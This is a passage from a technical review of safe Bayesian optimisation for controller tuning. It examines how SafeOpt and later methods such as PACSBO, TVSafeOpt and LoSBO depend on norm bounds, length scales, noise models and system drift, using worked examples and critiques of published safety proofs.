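Reports from hardware are more favourable than the simulations. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned their quadrotor with β = 2 and had no failures, and other groups have reported successes with 3 and 4. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimisation in control and robotics, and they still see practical value in such constants. Two of them, Menn and Trimpe, also worked on the simulations, so their judgement is not independent. It is consistent with the 2024 simulation paper, which takes the hardware successes as evidence that SafeOpt-type methods behave cautiously in practice without ensuring hard constraints.

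One reason for the successes may be short length scales, which make the model's uncertainty grow quickly away from the data. Stenger and colleagues found that users of safe Bayesian optimisation choose short length scales most often. In the earlier worked example, halving the length scale at β = 2 cuts the first safe radius from 0.092 to 0.046. Raising β from 2 to 4 at the original length scale gives almost the same radius, 0.045. A small multiplier can therefore still produce cautious steps if the length scale is short for the system at hand. Wischnewski and colleagues, who also used β = 2, reported violations and traced them to wrong model settings of this kind.

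A few runs without a violation are weak evidence of a low violation rate. At the simulated average rate of 3.95%, there is a 45% chance that twenty independent runs would all avoid a violation. An engineer would need 299 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Those runs would have to be on the system in question, because the risk differs so much between functions.

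Fiedler and colleagues argue that adjusting β from experience until violations stop defeats the purpose of SafeOpt, which is meant for systems on which even the first violation is unacceptable. If a user tunes β by trial and then runs SafeOpt, the tuning is part of the procedure, and its violations count too. Copying β = 2 from an earlier paper avoids the tuning, but it gives up the strict safety requirement and amounts to a form of cautious optimisation. Fiedler and colleagues therefore decline to rank Real-β-SafeOpt against the hand-set version, because the two address different problems.

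The reply is convincing when β is tuned on the real system, but less so when the user can tune it in a simulator or on a prototype that is allowed to break. Even then, a β that works on the substitute carries over to the real system only if that system is no rougher, which is again an assumption about smoothness.

Without a reliable way to derive B, a computed β is also a guess, and Real-β-SafeOpt with B = 2.5 was unsafe. But the guess about B concerns a definite property of the system, and if it is right, the guarantee follows. A constant β has no such link to the system, and Fiedler and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that it is unclear how anyone could derive one from real-world properties. A constant also stays fixed while the prescribed β rises with each informative test, so a value that is large enough early in a run may be too small later.

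A user who can tolerate an occasional violation can still use β = 2 or 3. But without the guarantee, the case for SafeOpt depends on how well it performs against methods designed for cautious search.

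## The unknown smoothness of the real system

Even when the software computes β from the theorem's formula, the user must supply the norm bound B and the kernel. Both describe how smooth the real system is.

### Why engineering knowledge gives no norm bound

Engineers often know the range of an output, or roughly how fast it responds to a parameter, but neither fact bounds the RKHS norm. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists the norms of some simple functions on the interval [−1, 1] under three Matérn kernels of increasing smoothness. The function |x| stays between 0 and 1, and its slope never exceeds 1. Its norm is 1.53 under the roughest kernel but infinite under the other two, because of the kink at zero. The function sin(2πx) has no kink, and its norm rises from 4.5 to 21.2 to 64.7 as the kernels get smoother.

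Safety constraints often have kinks because many of them depend on the worst moment of a trial. In the steering example, the margin depends on the largest deviation during the lap, so it usually has a kink where a small change of settings moves that deviation from one corner to another. No finite B is then valid over a continuous range of settings under the squared exponential kernel or the two smoother Matérn kernels. On the finite grid that SafeOpt searches, every function has a finite norm, but the norm of a kinked function grows without limit as the grid gets finer.

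Fiedler and colleagues reviewed several formulas for the norm in 2024 and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Some formulas need the function's frequency content or its coefficients in a special basis, so using them requires already knowing the function that the run is meant to learn. Others need only the function's values at finitely many settings, but these values must be exact, and in general one can compute only a lower bound on the norm from them.

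Finite data give a lower bound on the true function's norm, because the smoothest curve through the measurements has a norm no larger than the true function's. Suppose three noise-free tests at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 all return 1, and the kernel is squared exponential with length scale 0.2. The smoothest curve through these points has norm 1.25. If the true function drops to −1 at 0.25, its norm is at least 8.1, but the three measurements would be the same.

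A bound that is too small is dangerous. In the simulations described earlier, an understated norm led to 1,338 unsafe runs out of 10,000. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, try bounds that are too small and too large on the same function, which has norm 5. SafeOpt tested unsafe settings with B = 1, and with B = 25 it stayed safe but did not find the optimum within its budget. In another of their examples, the bound was five times too large and the algorithm could not certify any setting as safe, so the search never began.

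Choosing a very large B therefore doesn't solve the problem, and Fiedler and colleagues add that users cannot tell what counts as "very large". For sin(2πx), a bound of 30 is more than enough with the middle Matérn kernel but less than half of what is needed with the smoothest one.

### When the length scale is wrong

A function can lie outside the model's function space even if the user has picked the right kernel family. Take a single bump, f(x) = exp(−x²/2ℓ₀²), with ℓ₀ = 0.2. Under a squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, its norm satisfies

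‖f‖² = ℓ₀² / (ℓ √(2ℓ₀² − ℓ²)), as long as ℓ < √2 · ℓ₀.

| Length scale in the model | Norm of the bump |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.70 |
| 0.10 | 1.23 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.10 |
| 0.28 | 1.89 |
| 0.283 or more | infinite |

A length scale about 41% too long is enough to make every finite B wrong. One that is too short does much less harm. Dividing the length scale by c multiplies the norm of any function in the original space by at most c^(d/2), where d is the number of parameters. With three parameters, a user who has a valid B for a length scale of 0.4 could switch to 0.2 and keep the bound valid by multiplying B by about 2.8.

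Researchers disagree about how restrictive this premise is. Tokmak and colleagues call it generally unrestrictive, because common kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Fiedler and colleagues accept this result but consider membership of the space a much more stringent requirement than approximation. For a safety proof, they are right, because the approximating function may have a far larger norm than the user's B. Even if B were valid for the approximating function, the band would cover that function and could still miss the real one.

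In the steering example, a longer length scale made a rejected setting pass the safety test. If the longer value is wrong, the model understates its uncertainty about settings that haven't been tried. For example, if the correct length scale is 0.2, one lap gives almost no information about a setting 0.4 away, but that setting would pass the test at β = 2 under a model with a length scale of 0.8.

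The formula for β does not correct this error and can make it worse. Suppose the car has done two laps at settings 0.2 apart, with the noise values used earlier (R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01). The noise part of β falls from 4.24 with the correct length scale to 3.99 with the overlong one, because under the overlong scale the second lap counts as nearly a repeat of the first.

A correct norm doesn't help either if it belongs to a different kernel from the one in the model. In one experiment in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), SafeOpt used the true function's norm under the true kernel but modelled the function with another kernel. It found better settings than the competing method but broke the safety requirement.

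### Why learning the length scale during the run is dangerous

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation commonly re-estimates the length scale by maximum likelihood, which picks the value that makes the data so far most probable. In a safe run, the early data all come from a small region around the seed settings, and that region can look much smoother than the rest.

Suppose the first two laps use settings 0.05 apart and both give a margin of 1.5 metres. For two equal readings, the likelihood keeps rising as the length scale grows, so the software picks the longest value in its search range. If that range has no upper limit, the model predicts a margin of 1.49 metres at every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Every controller then passes the safety test at β = 2, and even at β = 20. With this noise, the same happens for any two margins near 1.5 metres that differ by less than about 0.14 metres.

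The evidence for this conclusion is very weak, because an unlimited length scale is only about twice as likely as the correct value of 0.2 in this example. Maximum likelihood passes only a single value to the safety test, so the test doesn't account for this uncertainty.

Physical systems are often less smooth where they are unsafe. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant *a* at every time step. At *a* = 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to less than 0.0001 after 100,000 steps. At *a* = 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. This change is hard to predict from data collected where the system is stable.

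Most authors, including Fiedler and colleagues, therefore fix the kernel before the run, as the proof requires. Fixing the length scale prevents early data from lengthening it, but the user still has to choose its value. Stenger and colleagues point out that it is not always clear how to choose it for a truly unknown system. Wrong settings of this kind have caused safety violations on a race car.

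Researchers often rescale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and then choose a length scale by judgement. Tokmak and colleagues used 0.1 in most of their 2025 simulations and 0.2 on a real pendulum. A later simulation study, *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025), used a length scale of 0.3 for a test function generated with 0.1, and the reported run stayed safe. A wrong length scale does not always cause a violation, so a safe run cannot confirm that the length scale was right.

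Another approach is to learn the length scale but make the safety test allow for every plausible value. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) computes a confidence region for the length scale and the model's other hyperparameters (adjustable numbers), and widens the band to account for every value in that region. In the two-lap example, the region would normally still include 0.2, because the data are only weak evidence against it. In *Towards safe multi-task Bayesian optimization* (2024), Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler extended this approach to runs that combine measurements of the real system with easier-to-obtain measurements from simplified models. They tested it only in simulation.

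Both results are meant to bound violations, but the confidence region comes from a probability distribution over the hyperparameters. With only a few measurements, that distribution depends heavily on the user's prior. If the prior gives almost no weight to short length scales, the region may exclude the true length scale.

### PACSBO: estimating the norm during the run

Instead of asking the user for B, an algorithm can try to estimate it from the measurements. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, built such an estimate into SafeOpt. After each test, the method works as follows:

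1. A small neural network proposes a value for B. Its inputs are the norm of the model's prediction and a measure of how densely the tests cover the parameter range. Tokmak and colleagues trained it on simulated SafeOpt runs with known norms.
2. The computer draws many random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. Each function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, so its norm is easy to calculate. The measurements determine some of the weights, and the computer draws the others at random from a range set by the user.
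3. The method accepts B if it is at least the average norm of these functions plus a margin for sampling error. Otherwise it draws more functions and, if necessary, multiplies B by a safety factor.

The theorem shows that B is at least the true norm with a chosen probability, assuming that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The result depends mainly on this assumption, because the theorem adds only an allowance for estimating the average from a finite number of draws. Tokmak and colleagues left a safety proof for the whole algorithm to future work.

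For a function whose true norm was 1, the method required a B of 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. The first figure mostly reflects the user's choices, because random functions with 100 bumps and weights between −1 and 1 have a typical norm of √(100/3), or about 5.8, before any measurement. With a budget of a few dozen tests, these choices affect B for much of the run.

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail if the true norm is large, the data are few and the range of weights is too narrow. A rough system can meet all three conditions at the start of a run, when the least data has been collected.

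They also tested the method with a range that was deliberately too narrow, on a function of norm 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tested an unsafe setting, while PACSBO stayed safe. They note that the theorem guarantees little with a range this narrow, so the neural network's estimate is probably what kept PACSBO safe. On a real rotating-arm pendulum like the one in the *GoSafe* experiment, PACSBO tuned two controller gains in 15 tests without a failure.

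### A safety theorem with a different assumption

The 2025 paper by Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues proves the missing safety theorem. It replaces the average norm with a high percentile. In the experiments, the computer drew 1,000 random functions and discarded the nearly 80 with the largest norms. B was the largest remaining norm, or a neural network's estimate if that was higher.

The new assumption is that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. If so, at the settings used, B is large enough with probability at least 90%, a figure that holds with 99% confidence over the random draws. The band fails with probability at most δ = 0.01. Together, these give a whole run at least an 89.1% chance of having no violations, so the theorem would allow violations in up to about one run in nine.

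Users can raise this to 99% under the same theorem by drawing about 1,330 random functions, but B is then larger. The extra draws reduce only the sampling risk and do not make the real system more likely to resemble the random functions.

The real system is fixed, and nobody can draw further examples from the process that produced it. Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption imposes a prior on the function and essentially puts them in a Bayesian setting. The 89.1% is therefore partly an average over hypothetical systems, whereas the probability in SafeOpt's original theorem refers only to noise on one system.

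They also argue that their random functions cover a wide range, with norms of up to 500. A function reaches 500 only if all 500 bumps coincide and have the maximum weight. With independent weights between −1 and 1, the typical norm before any data is taken into account is √(500/3), or about 13. A system with a norm of 100 would be far outside what the method normally generates.

Two details of the paper weaken the guarantee further. The proof keeps the smaller of the old and new estimates of B after each test. If smooth early data produce an estimate that is too low, rougher data later in the run cannot raise it. (The printed pseudocode keeps the larger estimate, which cannot be intended, because the estimate starts at infinity.)

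The other problem is that, as printed, the model has a noise variance of σ², but the formula for β uses σ as the variance. With the paper's values of σ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the noise part of β after one test is 0.37, while the formula that matches the model gives 4.29. An overestimated B may make up for the difference in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

In an encouraging test on 200 functions, the method underestimated the norm only twice, well within the 10% it allows. But these functions had norms between 1 and 10, below the typical norm of the random functions, and the measurements came from the whole parameter range. The test therefore did not cover the dangerous case in which all early data come from a small, smooth region.

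Tokmak and colleagues also compared their method with SafeOpt on six simulated control tasks with up to eight parameters. Their method stayed safe and improved performance on all six. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when B was small, for example by crashing a simulated lunar lander, and mostly explored little or stopped early when B was large. On the real pendulum, their method had no violations in 30 tests.

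Part of the improvement came from using local norms. The algorithm places small cubes around the tested settings and estimates a separate norm in each, so rough behaviour far away need not slow the search. This works with the paper's Matérn kernel. With a squared exponential kernel, restricting the function to a cube cannot lower its true norm, because a function in that kernel's space is determined by its values on any small cube. Even with a Matérn kernel, the norm in a cube that crosses the safety boundary still reflects the rough behaviour on the other side.

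### Newer work on norms and imperfect models

Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm much more accurately, but they use data that a safe run cannot provide. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and calculate the norm of the smoothest curve through each set of points. These norms rise towards the true norm at a rate that depends on the function's smoothness, so the researchers can fit a curve to them and estimate where they will level off. For sin(2πx) under the middle Matérn kernel, they estimated a norm of 21.190, and the true norm is 21.192.

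A second version of the method aims to give an upper bound on the norm. Wenzel and colleagues state that it succeeded in every case where they knew the true norm, but their own results include a small exception, an estimate of 4.49873 for a true norm of 4.49880. The method needs noise-free measurements and the freedom to test any point, and the experiments used up to 513 points for one parameter and 6,561 for two. It does not cover the squared exponential kernel. An engineer could apply it to a simulator before a run, but would then have to assume that the real machine is no rougher than the simulator.

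Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use the norm. The user chooses a set of basis functions and a probability distribution for their weights. The computer draws many functions consistent with the data, and the confidence band at each setting runs from the lowest draw to the highest. The band allows for sudden jumps if the chosen functions contain them.

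The result bounds violations if the true function comes from the same distribution as the draws. However, the guarantee applies to each test separately, so the failure probabilities add up over a run. The basic version also needs more than a million draws to reach 99% coverage for one score and one constraint on a grid of 2,500 settings, although a refined version may produce tighter bands. In a pendulum experiment with 20 iterations, Tokmak and colleagues recorded no violations.

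Many recent safety results still assume that the user knows B:

- *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) handles different kinds of noise but takes the norm as known.
- *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) derives new confidence bands from a known B, an assumption it describes as common in the literature.
- The 2025 multi-agent study by Tokmak and colleagues sets B to 1 in its numerical examples and to 5 in a simulation of a vehicle convoy.

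*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes a known B, but uses it only to bound the difference between an existing model and the real system. A good simulator could reduce this difference and so allow a smaller B. The user would still have to justify the chosen B, and the paper points out that no policy can be certified as safe without some assumption about the unknown system.

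Other research allows the true function to lie outside the kernel's space, but its guarantees cover only performance, not safety. *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) assumes that some function in the space stays within ε of the true one everywhere. It bounds the regret, the total performance lost over n tests compared with always using the best setting. Earlier bounds had an error term of √γₙ · nε, where γₙ is the maximum information gain, and the paper reduces this term to about nε for a large class of kernels.

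Their problem has no safety constraint, and a low total regret can include a few disastrous tests. The same applies to an earlier method by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm bound until the model's space contains the true function. Tokmak and colleagues note that this method guarantees neither safety nor a time by which the space will contain the function, so a run intended to be safe could violate a constraint long before then.

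## Noise, drift and constraints that are measured imperfectly

Even if a user knew the right kernel and norm, the safety theorem would still require a correct noise model and a system that does not change between tests. It also applies only to the average result at each setting, whereas a single bad trial can wreck a machine.

### When the noise premise fails

The standard proof holds only if large measurement errors are at least as rare as under a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation R. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann give network delays and radar and lidar readings as examples of noise with heavier tails. They test with noise from Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. It looks almost Gaussian on a plot, but it produces an error of more than five standard deviations about once in 4,300 readings,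 compared with once in 1.7 million for a Gaussian.

Most papers also assume that the noise is equally strong at every setting, though the proof needs only an R large enough for the noisiest setting the search tests. But before the run, an engineer can measure noise only at settings already known to be safe, and those may be the quietest.

Noise often grows as a system approaches instability. If a system multiplies its deviation from a target by *a* and receives a random push with standard deviation 1 at every time step, the deviation's long-run standard deviation is 1/√(1 − a²), which is 2.3 at *a* = 0.9, 7.1 at *a* = 0.99 and 22 at *a* = 0.999. Short trials may end before the deviation spreads this far. In simulated linear systems, *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) found that the variance of a learning signal grew only moderately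 near the threshold of instability.

Some controllers add noise themselves. Stochastic model predictive control chooses actions partly at random, so two trials with the same settings give different results. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos, 2020) models the noise level as varying with the settings and reports better tuning on simulated tasks and a physical robot. *Bayesian Optimisation for Robust Model Predictive Control under Model Parameter Uncertainty* (Guzman, Oliveira and Ramos, 2022) calls constant-noise models unrealistic for such controllers. Both papers aim to improve performance and do not address safety during the search.

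An R that is too small quickly invalidates the confidence band. In the earlier example with a function that is zero everywhere, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the correct multiplier after one test is 3.72. If the noise at the tested setting is actually three times as strong, the band misses the true value about 21% of the time.

### A safe average and an unsafe trial

Two laps at the same setting can give different readings because the position sensor is imprecise or because the car really took a different line, for example in a gust of wind. Only the second can bring the car closer to the edge, but the model treats both as noise and predicts the average. *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends a safety margin when constraint measurements are noisy and individual violations matter.

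Suppose the car's margin varies from lap to lap, following a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. A lap violates the constraint if its own margin is below zero.

| Average margin at the setting | Laps that violate the constraint | Chance of at least one violation in 50 laps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.10 m | 16% | 99.98% |
| 0.20 m | 2.3% | 68% |
| 0.30 m | 0.13% | 6.5% |
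| 0.36 m | 0.016% | 0.8% |

Every setting in the table is safe in the theorem's sense, because its average margin is at least zero. To protect individual laps, the user can raise the threshold so that the method admits a setting only if its modelled worst case is at least 0.36 metres. If the confidence band holds, the chance of a violation in 50 laps is then below 1%. The higher threshold slows exploration. After a first lap with a margin of 1.5 metres, with β = 2 and a length scale of 0.2, it reduces the distance to the farthest permitted setting from 0.132 to 0.099.

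The risk for a given margin also depends on the noise model. With Student's t noise of the same standard deviation, the risk over 50 laps rises from 0.8% to about 6%. If the noise is Gaussian but its standard deviation is twice as large at the new setting, the risk is 84%.

Kirschner and colleagues set their margin at 10% of the critical value and averaged several measurements per test. Averaging estimates the mean more precisely, but if the system itself varies between repeats, and not only the measurements, each repeat is another chance of a violation. Ten laps at an average margin of 0.20 metres have a 21% chance of including at least one violation.

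Repeated trials can also show how the noise changes with the setting. *Safe Risk-averse Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning* (König, Ozols and colleagues, 2023) used ten trials per setting to tune four parameters of a high-precision positioning axis. Its method, RaGoOSE, learns the variance of the performance score and can penalise noisy settings. In two runs of 100 iterations, RaGoOSE violated no constraints and reduced the tracking error from 5.0 nanometres with the built-in auto-tuner to about 2.5. Each iteration took 32 seconds, compared with 1.6 for an earlier method that did not repeat trials.

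RaGoOSE models the noise in the constraint as constant, and König and colleagues leave varying constraint noise to future work. In a synthetic test, they counted a violation whenever the noisy reading exceeded the limit. This is correct if the noise is real variation between trials, but if it is sensor error, the count could miss real violations or include false ones.

The same uncertainty weakens methods that count violations as they go. According to *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, an optimiser can keep the violation rate below a chosen level with certainty if its constraint readings are free of noise, but at best with a chosen probability if they are noisy. *Safe Bayesian Optimization under Unknown Constraints* (Bergmann and Graichen, 2020) assumes that the noise in constraint readings is Gaussian and of known size.

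### Noise bounds from sampled scenarios

Tokmak and colleagues replace R with a noise source, a program that can generate random errors with the same distribution as the real ones. Their algorithm otherwise follows SafeOpt. For each test t, it computes β in three steps:

1. The program draws a number of random errors, which the paper calls scenarios.
2. The largest of them in absolute value becomes the bound eₜ on the real error in test t.
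3. The multiplier is βₜ = B + √(Λ/λ) · √(e₁² + … + eₜ²), where Λ is the largest eigenvalue of K(K + λI)⁻¹ and always lies below 1.

The third step uses N, the quantity in the standard proof that measures the accumulated effect of the noise. N is at most √Λ times the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The formula therefore accounts for the noise, however heavy its tails, if each real error stays within its bound.

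The guarantee has two probability levels. The first, ν, is the acceptable chance that a real error exceeds its bound. The second, κ, is the acceptable chance that the draws were unlucky and produced a bound that fails more often than ν allows. For one measured quantity, the program draws the smallest number m for which

(1 − ν)ᵐ ≤ 6κ / (π²t²).

The right-hand side shrinks with t, so that the chances of unlucky draws add up to no more than κ over the whole run. With the paper's values of ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, the first test requires 71 draws and the fiftieth requires 145.

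According to the theorem, with 99.9% confidence in the draws, the whole run is safe with at least 90% probability. As printed, the proof does not establish this, because ν applies to each test separately. If each of 50 errors stays within its bound with probability 90%, independently of the others, the probability that all of them do is 0.5%. A user could fix this by setting ν = 0.1/50 = 0.002, which requires between 3,700 and 7,600 draws per test. Drawing that many samples from a standard distribution takes little computation.

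The flaw may matter little when the noise is Gaussian. The band holds as long as the sum of the squared bounds exceeds the sum of the squared errors, and the largest of 71 Gaussian draws is typically about 2.6 standard deviations. But the same excess also makes the method slow. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, λ = 0.01 and ν = 0.1, the noise adds about 19 to β after 50 tests. In the earlier worked example, a β of 10 was enough to stop the search.

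Tokmak and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Franka robot arm that had to reach a target position. The search tuned two controller parameters from a single safe starting point, and the constraint required the distance to the target to fall fast enough. The best-performing settings lay close to the constraint limit. In 200 tests, the method improved the controller without violating the constraint. However, the simulated noise was Gaussian, equally strong everywhere and small (standard deviation 0.01), so the standard method would have covered it too.

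Only a synthetic example included heavy-tailed noise. The noise at setting *a* was |a|/5 times a Student's t variable, and the new method stayed safe while the standard one tested an unsafe setting. But Tokmak and colleagues gave the standard method R = 0.00001, which is 10,000 times smaller than the noise scale of 0.1 at *a* = 0.5. The result shows that a badly wrong R is dangerous, but not how the standard method would perform with a generous one.

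The theorem still requires the RKHS norm, which Tokmak and colleagues set to 1 in every experiment, and a noise source that matches the real noise at each tested setting. A few dozen readings are unlikely to contain an error that occurs once in 4,300, so a noise source fitted to them could miss the heavy tail. The paper leaves noise sources learned from data to future work.

### When the system changes

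A setting that was safe yesterday may be unsafe today, but ordinary SafeOpt cannot represent such a change, because old measurements never lose weight.

Safe tuning can fail when the system changes during a run. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) tuned four gains of a small quadcopter's position controller with β = 2, then changed the gains of a lower-level controller partway through the run. In simulation, a version of SafeOpt that kept exploring crashed in all 50 runs, while a version that had stopped exploring and kept its best controller did not crash. On the real quadcopter, with a larger change, each version crashed in 2 of 10 runs.

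The proposed method compares each reading with the model's prediction. If the difference is too large, it discards the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts again. It had no crashes in simulation or on hardware. The simulated comparison is convincing, but no crashes in 10 hardware runs, against two crashes for the alternative, is weak evidence of an advantage. The hardware runs were also not fully independent, because one test could influence the next.

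Safety here depends on a backup controller that works in every condition and on reliable detection of every relevant change. The quadcopter must also survive the first trial after a change, because the method can't detect the change before then. Detection is hardest during exploration, when the method tests settings with uncertain predictions and only a large deviation stands out. The theoretical detection threshold also grows over time, which could make the method miss later changes, so Holzapfel and colleagues lowered it.

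#### TVSafeOpt

*Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) describes TVSafeOpt, an algorithm that models gradual change directly. Its kernel measures similarity in time as well as between settings, so measurements have less influence as they age.

In the steering example, suppose the earlier kernel is multiplied by a squared exponential kernel over time with a length scale of 20 laps. After one lap with a margin of 1.5 metres, the worst-case margin for that setting is +1.29 metres at β = 2. If the car does not test the setting again, the worst case falls to +0.35 metres after 10 laps and −0.69 metres after 20. The setting drops out of the safe set after about 13 laps, even though nothing has gone wrong.

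TVSafeOpt also needs a bound L(t) on how much the constraint can change from one step to the next. A new setting x′ qualifies only if some setting x in the previous safe set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · d(x, x′) − L(t) ≥ h.

With a worst case of 1.29 metres and L = 10, settings within 0.129 units of the tested one count as safe if the car does not change. If its margin can fall by 0.3 metres per lap, that distance drops to 0.099 units. The safe set can shrink and may become empty.

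The user must therefore know how fast the system can change, as well as the kernel and a norm bound that now covers behaviour over time. An engineer might be able to bound gradual wear from maintenance records, but a sudden fault can exceed any bound derived from normal operation.

In a simulation of compressors, TVSafeOpt's safe set contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's. It still included some, so the method could have tested settings that break a constraint. The set also covered 40.0% less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's regret was 74.9% higher. The experiments appear to use a simplified version without Lipschitz constants, so they don't test the rule with L(t).

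Modelling how a system changes over time can make a search more dangerous if the optimiser has no safety rule. The model gives old data less weight, so uncertainty grows, and an ordinary optimiser explores uncertain settings. In *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* (2022), one such method responded to an abrupt change by testing the edges of the parameter range, and several of the resulting controllers were unstable. The paper's own method still produced two unstable controllers. Adding the assumption that the cost function is convex, or bowl-shaped, prevented them, which suggests that such prior knowledge can sometimes be enough to keep tuning safe.

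If a system keeps drifting, a safe method would also have to keep testing to maintain performance, and every test carries some risk. *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) studies optimisation without safety constraints and bounds the average regret in terms of the rate of change. This average generally cannot fall to zero while the drift continues.

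### Coarse grids and merged constraints

SafeOpt's grid can stop a search or leave gaps in the safety guarantee. König and colleagues used a rule of thumb that gives neighbouring grid points a similarity of 0.95. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 0.2, the spacing is 0.064. In the earlier worked example, with a single measurement of 1, the safe radius is 0.061 at β = 3 and smaller at larger values of β. No neighbouring grid point would count as safe, so the search could not move.

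A finer grid allows smaller steps but takes longer to search. TVSafeOpt's experiments used grids of 100 × 100 and 60 × 60 × 60, and the second has 216,000 points for only three parameters.

If the norm bound holds only on the grid, the theorem does not apply to the settings in between. This matters when a machine cannot jump from one setting to another. Kirschner and colleagues note that accelerators may need gradual changes because their feedback systems cannot follow abrupt ones. The machine could then pass through an unsafe setting between two safe grid points.

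Users with many constraints can save computing time by merging them into one, the maximum of the normalised signals. But this maximum can have a kink where a different signal becomes the largest. The merged constraint may then have no valid norm bound under the smoother kernels, even if each original constraint satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that either such a kink or noise near a limit caused an interlock during an accelerator run with a merged constraint.

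Merging signals by taking their maximum also biases the noise. If 224 signals have the same true value and independent Gaussian errors, their largest reading exceeds that value by about 2.8 standard deviations on average. This bias is conservative when high readings are dangerous, but it violates the assumption that errors average zero.

Separate models need not make the search much more cautious. In the example with one test, R = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, splitting δ = 0.01 among 224 constraints raises the noise part of β only from 3.72 to 4.96. To save computing time without merging, Kirschner and colleagues suggest using the same covariance matrix for all the constraints, which avoids repeating the most demanding calculation.

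### Lost and wrong readings

Sometimes the most informative measurements are missing. At the accelerator that Kirschner and colleagues tuned, the interlock stopped the beam before the computer registered the measurement that triggered it. If software simply skips such a trial, the model stays the same and a deterministic selection rule will choose the same setting again. Recording the missing value as a violation is safer. Kirschner and colleagues also used the machine's warning limits as constraints where they existed, instead of the higher limits that stop the beam, so that the system could record some violations and learn from them.

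Missing data can also bias comparisons between methods. *On Controller Tuning with Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization* leaves unstable trials out of its regret figures because regret is not well defined for them. As the paper acknowledges, this favours the method that produces unstable controllers more often.

A wrong reading can be more dangerous than a missing one because the model is fitted to it. If a sensor overstates the car's margin by 0.3 metres on every lap, further laps only narrow the model's uncertainty around the wrong value. Only an independent measurement can reveal such an offset, and a safety margin protects against it only if it is at least as large as the offset. Occasional errors, such as those from faulty data transmission on a test car, are easier to catch by repeating the trial.

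Some constraints include a quantity that nobody can measure. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) considers a trial in which a new drug must not be much worse at lowering a patient's blood pressure than the standard treatment would have been. Each patient receives only one of the two, so the outcome of the other must be estimated. If the algorithm treats a single best estimate as the truth, it can violate the constraint more often than permitted.

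Avery and colleagues instead use data from earlier patients to calculate an upper bound on the standard treatment's effect that holds with a chosen probability. They then lower the permitted violation rate to allow for cases in which the bound fails. The earlier patients must resemble the new ones, or the algorithm must reweight the earlier data to correct for the difference. If the patient population drifts, the method gives every second patient the standard treatment to keep the comparison data current.

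## Methods that rest on other assumptions

The norm bound is the hardest premise of SafeOpt's proof for users to supply. Some newer methods replace it with an assumption that engineers may find easier to judge, and one method assumes almost nothing about the system but gives a weaker guarantee. Methods with a backup controller keep the norm bound, but they monitor each trial and intervene if it goes badly.

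### A bound on the slope

Fiedler and colleagues designed LoSBO, the Lipschitz-only variant from their simulations, so that safety does not depend on the Gaussian process at all. After a reading y at setting x, a new setting x′ joins the safe set if

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is an upper bound on the measurement error and the other symbols mean the same as in SafeOpt's original rule.

The proof is the same induction as for SafeOpt, with y − E in place of the modelled worst case. The reading is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is at most E, so f(x) ≥ y − E. Therefore f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h, and x′ is safe.

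In the steering example, suppose a lap gives a margin of 1.5 metres, E is 0.1 metres and L is 10 metres per unit. The next lap may use any setting within (1.5 − 0.1)/10 = 0.14 units of the first. If a lap at the edge of that region gives a margin of 0.5 metres, it extends the safe set by 0.04 units. A margin of 0.1 metres would not extend it at all.

This guarantee is deterministic if L and E are valid. Users can re-estimate the length scale during the run or adjust β by trial and error, both of which are dangerous in SafeOpt.

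A slope bound can also hold for a function with kinks, even though kinks can make the norm infinite. If the car's margin at each corner changes by at most L per unit, the smallest of those margins also changes by at most L per unit, even at a kink where the worst corner changes.

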